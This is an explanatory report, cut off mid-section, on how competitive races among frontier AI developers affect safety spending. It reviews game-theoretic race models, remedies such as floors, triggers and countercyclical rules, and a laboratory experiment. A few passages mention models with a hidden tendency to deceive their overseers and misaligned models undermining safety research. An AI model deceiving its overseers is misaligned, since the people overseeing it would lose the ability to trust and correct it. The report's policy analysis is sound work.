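# Keeping AI developers' safety investment from shrinking when competitive pressure peaks

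## What counts as safety investment and what puts it under pressure

Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and testing time that an AI developer devotes to making its models less likely to cause serious harm. The developers discussed here are the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Serious harm includes misuse, such as using a model to help build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and loss of control over a model that pursues aims its developers never intended. Each company mostly sets its own level of safety investment and can therefore reduce it.

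There are good reasons to expect developers to invest too little in safety. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the harms fall on third parties, so a developer that skimps on safety does not bear all the harm that results. It adds that a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, and that this problem grows with competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts the episode and identifies the obstacle to a slowdown: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

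Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, since lenders grow careless in booms. They responded with rules that require more of banks in good times and may ease in bad ones. Whether similar rules could work for AI depends on exactly what they are meant to protect, and from what.

### The four parts

Safety staff are the researchers and engineers who study how models misbehave, build safeguards and try to break them. Their experiments on large models need computing power, or compute, from the same scarce chips the developer uses for everything else. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer; a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. Money pays for staff, chips and outside auditors. Testing time is the interval between finishing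 a model and releasing it. It need not appear in any budget, and a manager can shorten it by moving the launch date earlier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar list. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires companies to give their risk managers staff, money, computing power and access to information. The list omits time, which may be the easiest resource to cut.

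All four are inputs, and more input does not guarantee a safer model. Gan assumes that a developer which quadruples the share of compute going to safety learns only one and a half times as fast. Headcount in particular is becoming a poor guide, because it now misses much of the effort, and compute captures more of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", in a prospectus published in October 2026, before its sale of shares to the public. Ten people directing many AI agents might do more than a hundred people working without them, or they might do less than they think, since Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine that work.

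### Where safety work shades into product work

Much of what developers call safety work also helps sell their products. Training a model to do what its user asks, and to refuse what it should refuse, makes it both less dangerous and more useful, so a company can honestly record the cost as either safety or product development.

The classification matters because competition may push the two kinds of work in opposite directions. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency pays for extra safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may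 still invest too little, because its fees do not fully reflect the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, so the result applies to errors that cost the seller money and does not predict spending on dangers that customers don't see.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI races, suggests counting as safety only what doesn't help a developer compete. This definition answers the common objection that competition often improves safety, as when carmakers advertise their crash protection. Rivalry will supply the safety that wins customers, so the worry is about the rest. Dafoe also argues that competition can harm safety even when outsiders bear none of the damage, though he grants that harm to outsiders makes matters much worse. Someone who alone bears a risk may still rationally accept more of it to keep up in a harder contest, much as bidders in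 an auction where everyone pays, including the losers, will waste money trying to win.

His residual is the right thing to watch, though it is hard to measure from outside. Suppose a developer spends 20 units on making its model obedient and polite and 10 on looking for hidden aims and dangerous abilities. In a race, it raises the first to 30 and cuts the second to 5. Its reported safety investment grows from 30 units to 35, while the part that no customer pays for halves. Any rule that counts only total "safety spending" encourages this substitution.

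### Level and share

Even with honest accounting, a developer's safety investment can be measured in two ways, which can move in opposite directions. The safety level is the absolute amount of people, chips and dollars devoted to safety. The safety share is that amount as a fraction of the developer's total research and development effort. If a developer goes from 10 units out of 100 to 15 out of 300, a claim of record safety spending and a charge of neglect can both be true, because its spending on safety rises 50 percent while its share halves from 10 percent to 5 percent.

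Whether the level or the share of safety investment matters more depends on the kind of safety work. The level matters more for work that produces lasting knowledge, such as a better method of detecting deception, which protects every later model. Gan treats safety knowledge this way, as a stock that keeps lowering the danger. Other work has to grow with the number of new models and the ways of using them. Tripling either requires roughly three times as much testing, so for this work 15 units out of 300 is a real decline. Researchers at the University of Chicago Harris School are referring to the share when they argue that as more firms enter the market, each one devotes a larger part of its resources to speed and a smaller part to safety.

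In a slump, safety's share can rise while its level falls. If the same developer shrinks from 300 units to 150 and cuts safety from 15 to 12, the share rises from 5 percent to 8 percent even though a fifth of the safety work has stopped. Tracking only the share would miss this damage, but the share is still needed in a boom, when tracking only the level would miss the harm.

AI developers' compute is growing fast enough that holding safety's share of it constant has a very different result from holding the amount constant. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months. A developer that kept safety at 5 percent of all its compute would then have four times as much safety compute after a year, while one that kept the amount constant would see the share fall to 1.25 percent. The share also depends on which compute is counted in the total. In Gan's baseline, 5 percent of all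 compute goes to safety, 50 percent to research on stronger models, and the rest to serving customers. If only the two kinds of research are counted, safety's share is about 9 percent.

### Competitive pressure as a slope

Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with a little more effort to win, holding its rivals' effort fixed. This is the slope of the curve that plots the chance of winning against effort. There is no pressure if luck alone settles the contest, or if the developer is so far ahead or behind that a little more effort changes nothing. Pressure can be high between close rivals.

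A formula that Gan uses for the contest shows why. With two developers, and a lead of $d$ months for one of them, that developer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}},$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) says how decisive a head start is. At $\kappa = 0$ the contest is a lottery. The slope of this curve, the gain in $p$ from one more month of lead, is $\kappa p(1-p)$. The product $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of one quarter when $p$ is one half, that is, when the two are level. Gan's baseline sets $\kappa$ at 0.075 per month; the table works out the slope for that value and for a contest twice as decisive.

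| Lead over the rival | Chance of winning, baseline | Gain from one more month | Chance of winning, twice as decisive | Gain from one more month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.9 points | 50% | 3.8 points |
| One year | 71% | 1.5 points | 86% | 1.8 points |
| Three years | 94% | 0.4 points | over 99% | under 0.1 points |

In the baseline, even a one-year lead removes less than a fifth of the competitive pressure. In the more decisive contest, peak pressure is twice as high, but the same lead halves it. So a lead gives a developer some room for caution, and how much depends on whether customers can easily switch later to a better model.

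Dafoe's slope measures how the chance of winning changes with effort, while the table shows how it changes with months, so connecting them requires converting effort into months. In Gan's baseline, an extra percentage point of compute for capability research brings the finish forward by about 0.11 months. A developer level with its single rival that moved all its safety compute, 5 percent of the total, into capability research would finish about half a month earlier and raise its chance of winning by roughly one percentage point. Even that small gain may be tempting because the prize may be very large, and the temptation is the slope multiplied by the value of winning. The shape of the curve is more reliable than the numbers, because Gan chose $\kappa$ to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed and did not measure it in any market.

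Under the formula, a developer a year behind also faces the same pressure as one a year ahead, but people may not behave that way. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind was what pushed participants towards unsafe choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states and reaches a result closer to the slope. When the rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

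### Three kinds of stress

In a race, money is plentiful and time is short. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so the company has the money to hire more safety researchers if it can find them. A race threatens testing time, and the compute and senior attention that could go to the next model instead. Safety investment may well keep rising in absolute terms while its share falls. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes how, in early 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models. The revised promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In Dafoe's terms, Anthropic kept the promise where the curve is flatter but allowed itself to drop it where the curve is steepest.

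**A funding downturn** puts the level of safety investment at risk. A developer short of money cuts what it can cut quickly and what brings in no revenue, and safety research of Dafoe's residual kind is both. Long contracts make this worse because a company cannot easily reduce spending it has already committed to. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and, by Mowshowitz's count, roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. If investors pull back from the whole industry, every developer slows down and testing time may even lengthen. But if they pull back from only one company, it faces a downturn while still racing its competitors. All this is conjecture for now, since Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which Mowshowitz calls a slowdown.

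A political shift can put safety investment under pressure even when a developer has enough money and time. Governments may stop asking for tests, or begin to punish companies that insist on limits. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has since told investors that its public positions on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) discusses this warning alongside the risk of worse treatment in government contracts.

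The quarrel, which was about how the government may use a model, shows that a visible safety position can hurt a developer's business, but not that anyone cut safety research. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios, though Anthropic also rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Under this kind of pressure, developers would probably drop the public parts of safety work first, such as published test results and refusals of particular uses, and keep less visible technical research longer.

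### Four kinds of remedy

Economists call something procyclical when it moves with the cycle and so makes the swings worse. Caution that weakens as a boom or race builds is procyclical, and so is protective spending that falls in a slump. A countercyclical policy works against the cycle by requiring more protection while the boom or race is building, or by saving resources then for bad times.

A floor is a minimum that doesn't change with conditions. It is simple to state and fairly simple to check, but its effect depends on whether it sets the level of safety work or its share of the total. For the developer that grew from 100 units to 300, a floor of 10 units soon becomes too small to matter. A floor of 10 percent would have required 30 units at the peak, but would have allowed safety work to drop to 15 after the fall to 150.

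A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges the developer to act once it is met. For example, if a model proves able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before release. Bengio and colleagues list such "if-then" commitments as one way to reduce risk. Triggers are attractive because they depend on how dangerous a model is, not on the developer's budget. But someone has to declare that the condition has been met, quite possibly just before a rival's launch.

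A reserve fund is money that a developer sets aside in good times and may spend only on a specified purpose, in this case continuing safety work. It suits a funding downturn but does little in a race, where the developer isn't short of money.

A countercyclical rule would raise the safety requirement as competition tightens. A developer might have to devote 10 percent of its research effort to safety in calm conditions and 15 percent when rivals are close. The model is bank regulators' countercyclical capital buffer. Such a rule needs a reliable measure of how close the race is. It also requires the most safety work when a delay most reduces a developer's chance of winning, so a developer that adopted it alone would be at the greatest disadvantage then. Binding every competing developer to the same rule would ease that problem. In Gan's contest, only differences in arrival dates affect the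 odds, so if every developer finishes a month later, no one's chance of winning changes.

Formal models, laboratory experiments, company records, laws and the history of other industries each bear on part of this problem, and the same two questions apply to all of them. When competitive pressure rose, how did the amount and share of safety investment change? Did any floor, trigger, fund or rule keep it from falling?

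## Formal models of safety spending in a race

In a formal model of a race, the modeller specifies what each developer can choose and what it wants, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. Such a model can explain how several developers, each acting sensibly, end up with less safety than any of them would like. It is a poor guide to the size of the shortfall because the modeller picks most of the numbers.

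### Why a race erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the simplest model, from which most later work descends. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is drawn at random between zero and a ceiling $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of precaution $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so a team's precaution reduces its speed one for one. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. When $\mu$ is high, capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners.

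A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All of them then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than losing is worth $se$ to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and now wins with a more dangerous system, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

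$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full precaution if that comes to more than 1. Fewer teams, less enmity and a technology that rewards skill over haste all raise $s$. Armstrong and colleagues accordingly suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little.

They also work out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with enmity at its maximum.

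| Teams | Ceiling on capability, $\mu$ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams worsens the outcome in each case here, though it can improve the outcome when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Letting teams know one another's capabilities also worsens the outcome. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its precautions at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. Its precautions therefore shrink as the race gets closer, from every precaution when its lead is large enough to none when it has no lead.

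*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models precaution as a budget decision. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, a smaller share goes to safety and the risk that AGI ends in doom rises.

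They also find a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains why in an account published by UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the same puzzle for states. Under standard investment theory, they should wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan treats the race as a preemption game, in which players move early for fear that someone else will.

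The critical number of firms matters for policy because the effect of extra money and chips on safety reverses there. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris, they may also make it safer in an industry with few firms, because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. A cap on compute could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry and improve it in a crowded one. A regulator would have to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because a wrong guess would lead to the opposite of the right policy.

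### When rivals hold back

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once, without reacting to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms watch each other and can change their speed at any moment to anything from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety line, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a steady speed $g$ between zero and one. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm passes the line, in which case both firms face a hazard, a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

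The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of racing away from the line. "Pacing" means the firms advance together along the line.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | Above 1 |

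Two firms that both race are faster by $1-g$ than two that both pace, and each firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the hazard is smaller than that, even a firm sure its rival would hold back would rather race. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down lowers the firm's own profit growth by $(1-g)\alpha$ without changing the rival's speed, so the firm keeps racing until the hazard exceeds that amount.

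In the middle band, firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. The band's width is $(1-g)\beta$, so it is wider the more each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a small leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would have earned it 0.3448, which is only 1.5 percent more but enough to keep the race going.

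Firms keep pacing in this band because each threatens to race forever if the other stops. The threat works only if firms detect a breach soon enough. If firms see each other's models only on release, after a lag of $L$, a firm that cheats can build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival responds. Pacing collapses once the lag exceeds a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company.

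That advice seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge is dangerous. But Armstrong's teams can use knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, while these firms can use it to hold back when a rival does. Even then, the benefit is uneven. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot restart once they stop. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

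If each firm in this second model immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further, with the rival standing still, falls to the level of the hazard. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop can also make it one. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

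Neither model contains a safety budget. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the speed of the safety line doesn't depend on what the firms spend, so the model cannot represent them cutting safety. It does show the effect of faster safety progress from outside the firms. If the hazard beyond the line is constant, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the two limits from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

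### The price of a month's delay

Gan asks how much safer a month's delay has to make the world before a racing developer accepts it. Three developers go through a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each chooses one fixed share of its compute for capability research and keeps it throughout. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. If there is none, each has a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize $\Pi$. Developer $n$ tries to maximise

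$$U_n = e^{-H}\, e^{-rT_n}\,(B + \Pi p_n).$$

$H$ is the industry's cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff, so the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. $T_n$ is the month the developer finishes, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, and $p_n$ is the developer's chance of winning the prize. That chance depends on arrival dates through the same kind of formula, with the same $\kappa$, as in the two-developer contest above.

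Suppose one of $N$ evenly matched developers does enough extra research to finish a month sooner. Let $V$ be the hazard the industry would add if every developer did the same.

1. **The danger.** One developer's haste adds only its own part, $V/N$, to the industry's hazard.
2. **The earlier payoff.** Everything the developer hopes to earn arrives a month sooner, which is worth $r$.
3. **The contest.** A month's head start raises its chance of the prize. Relative to the developer's total stake, this is worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

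The developer stops accelerating when the danger equals the two gains together. Multiplying through by $N$ gives

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A developer delays another month only if doing so would cut hazard by at least this much. With three developers, $r$ at 0.25 percent a month, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month.

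Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, a shared delay leaves everyone's odds unchanged, and the industry counts all of the added hazard. The hurdle is then just $r$, 0.25 percent a month. The cumulative hazard of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's baseline is about 1.39. A racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it removed at least about 6 percent of that hazard, while the industry acting together would accept one that removed about 0.2 percent.

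In the model, racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint profit cuts that share to 0.06 percent, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule can delay completion by no more than a year, the lowest achievable probability is 47 percent, so most of the reduction in risk depends on nearly halting capability research for years.

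Gan says these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan fitted $\kappa$ to reproduce an assumed race, which is largely why the contest accounts for most of the hurdle. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, and the gap between racing and the common rule narrows from 69 percentage points to 21. If that probability is below about 12 percent, no value of $\kappa$ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, though those researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff.

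The direction of the result is more robust than its size. As the number of developers grows from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5 to 8.3 to 10.6 percent a month, and the modelled probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although their model divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan's gives every new developer a full set of chips.

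### Raising every developer's safety share

Gan holds safety at 5 percent of compute throughout the race. Without this assumption, a developer would move the compute that serves customers into safety, because serving customers earns nothing in the model. The model therefore cannot show that competition reduces safety budgets, but it can show how racing developers respond when a rule raises the safety share for all of them.

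The third column of the table comes from working through Gan's formulas with research held at 50 percent. The other columns are Gan's results.

| Safety share required of all | Research share that racing developers choose | Catastrophe probability if research stayed at 50% | Catastrophe probability in the race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
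| 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the compulsory share from 5 to 25 percent cuts the modelled probability from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if developers had not reacted, so their faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. When Gan makes safety research more productive, faster racing also cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. With more safety knowledge, a month's delay removes less danger and falls short of the hurdle unless research is running faster. Gan uses these results to assess the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed.

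The modeled leak may be too large. At a 25 percent safety share, the racing developers put the other 75 percent into research and serve no customers. A real developer that did this would lose its income, so one that needs the income would probably speed up less. The modeled gain may also be too small, because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns for safety compute.

A floor on safety still looks better in this model if research's share of compute is also fixed. Fixing research at 50 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent would bring the probability to 46 percent with no delay, but customers' share would shrink from 45 to 25 percent. The resulting probability is about as good as under the best common rule on research alone that delays the finish by up to a year.

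### Restraint by one developer and by all

Any developer could slow down without waiting for a rule. Gan compares the effect of one developer doing this with the effect of all three showing the same restraint.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' response (from 50%) | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
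| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the lone developer achieves 27 to 30 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. In the most extreme case, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, but the developer gives up almost all chance of winning the prize.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's algebra suggests when to expect this. Near an even race among $N$ developers, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the ratio of the prize to the value of ordinary business, $\Pi/B$, is greater than $N(N-2)$, and otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two developers, but the prize must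 be worth more than three times the ordinary business with three developers and more than fifteen times with five. The restrained developer's exit tightens the contest among the rivals, which gives them more reason to hurry, but each also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

If a common rule held all developers to the same slow pace, each would gain by speeding up in secret, so the rule depends on quick detection, as does Fudenberg and Koh's pacing. In Gan's model, developers would not keep a voluntary pledge to follow such a rule.

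Other remedies change what developers gain by rushing. If each developer had to count all the danger its research adds, instead of a third of it, the hurdle would fall to 2.75 percent a month and the catastrophe probability to 33 percent. Full legal liability would do this in theory, but no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the industry. If the prize were awarded regardless of speed, the probability would drop to 12 percent. If all developers published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it also informs foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

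### When safety sells

In all the models so far, safety wins a developer no customers. Tsoy's model of a provider and the firms that build on it, such as the travel agencies with their chatbot, starts from the opposite assumption. The provider does some general safety training, $n$, and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add safety training of their own, $k$, and compete for customers. Accidents are expensive, and a firm's cost per unit sold is

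$$a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}},$$

where $b$ is the cost of poor safety training, $\rho$ (below one) reflects that general training helps a particular firm less than its own, and $\beta$ says how quickly training pays off.

A firm gains from lower costs partly by taking customers from its competitors. The industry as a whole does not, so each firm values a cost saving more than the industry does, by a factor of

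$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma},$$

where $m$ is the number of firms and $\gamma$, between zero and one, says how alike their products are. For five firms and $\gamma = 0.5$ the factor is 2.3. This is the reason for the overinvestment described earlier. In Gan's race the wish to take a rival's prize pays for speed, and here the wish to take its customers pays for safety.

"Overinvestment" here means spending more than is best for the industry's profit. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms may overinvest by that standard and still do too little for the public. Competition can also reduce total safety investment, because with more firms, each sells less and has less reason to invest in safety training.

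The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. If an audit forces it to do more, firms that do some training of their own cut it by exactly the amount of protection the provider adds, so the finished products are no safer. Total safety rises only when the provider does so much that the firms have no training left to cut. A minimum standard for the finished product avoids this offsetting, though a very strict one may lead firms to abandon the model. Fines, which raise $b$, and subsidies, which make training cheaper, both increase safety.

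*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how prices and subsidies affect safety spending in a race that could end in disaster. Among equal competitors, more expensive compute improves safety only if extra resources increase performance faster than they increase safety, so a tax on chips might help or harm. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. Smaller subsidies are riskier. They usually improve safety if the recipient is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often reduce it if the recipient is only somewhat more so. A possible explanation is that a modest subsidy lets a cautious developer catch up with the leader, making the race closer, whereas a large one puts it well ahead.

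### What the disagreement turns on

The models differ more in what developers give up for safety than in how they treat competition. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit, and in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, safety and speed draw on the same limited resources. Competition reduces safety in both models. In Tsoy's model, firms pay for safety with money, which doesn't slow them down. In Gan's model, developers can make room for safety by using less compute to serve customers, which doesn't slow them down either.

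Real safety investment combines features of Armstrong's and Tsoy's models. Testing time behaves like Armstrong's precaution, since each month of testing before release loses a month to a rival. Salaries for safety researchers are closer to Tsoy's training data, at least while money is plentiful. Compute falls in between, because it slows the race if it is taken from capability research and reduces revenue if it is taken from serving customers. A tighter race would probably cut testing time first and headcount last.

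Whether customers notice matters just as much. In Tsoy's formula, if accidents cost a firm nothing, $b$ is zero, and both the firms and the provider stop adding safety training. The optimistic result therefore holds only for errors that cost the seller money. For a model with a hidden tendency to deceive its overseers, $b$ may be close to zero until something goes wrong. The race models are the better guide to such dangers, which are Dafoe's residual.

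The third assumption is about who bears the harm. In the race models, a disaster ruins the developers themselves, so they have a selfish reason for caution, but they race anyway. The developers in these models don't weigh what the rest of the world would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. Because Gan's model also leaves out these losses, its common rule is best for the developers' profits, and a rule designed for the public might be even stricter.

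### Races that tighten

None of these models includes a developer that changes its safety share as competition rises and falls during a race. Armstrong's teams and Bueno de Mesquita's firms decide only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, and Gan's developers keep the same shares throughout. Fudenberg and Koh's own firms can change course at any time, but they have no safety budget to cut. The claim that safety investment shrinks when competitive pressure peaks is therefore an inference from comparing separate races.

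Comparisons between permanently calm and permanently tense races suggest that competitive pressure reduces safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. In Gan's model, making the contest twice as decisive raises the hurdle from 8.3 to about 15.8 percent a month, research to 95 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe to 81 percent. Making it half as decisive lowers research to 8 percent of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. But these comparisons cannot capture how a developer that expects a tense finish might prepare for it.

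Preparation could matter a good deal, because safety knowledge accumulates in Gan's model and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month takeoff. If the developers stopped all dedicated safety compute for those three months and kept the same speed, then by Gan's formulas the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. The same cut in the first three months would raise it to about 79 percent, because the developers would lack the knowledge that work would have produced for the rest of the race.

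When safety spending builds lasting knowledge, cutting it at the peak of competition does less harm than cutting it well before. This result depends on Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. It also leaves out work that can only happen at the end, such as testing the final model and fixing any problems found. Accumulated knowledge can't replace that work, which is also the part of safety work that slows a developer down in the race.

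*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains the most direct result about timing. When two evenly matched firms are slightly past the safety line, both are willing to pause until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance, they keep racing because they would be in danger throughout the long wait. Voluntary restraint therefore fails in this model when the gap between capability and safety is widest. A trigger that relies on developers' self-interest would have to take effect while the gap is still small, and a later trigger would need an outside authority to enforce it.

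## Laboratory experiments on risk-taking in a race

The race models predict what calculating developers would do. Experimenters instead put people in a simplified race, pay them according to how they finish, and record their choices during it. This gives some evidence on how caution changes during a race, a question the models leave open.

### A race with safe and unsafe steps

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a race game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and paired them at random. Each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point that round, and if both choose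 Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earns a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does.

The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round ends it with probability 0.2, for an average of nine. Whoever has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. Unsafe play has a cost only at the end, when a player who has won or tied may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is

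$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who finishes behind faces no setback.

The table shows a player's expected points if both players make the same choice in every round, and how often participants actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
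|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

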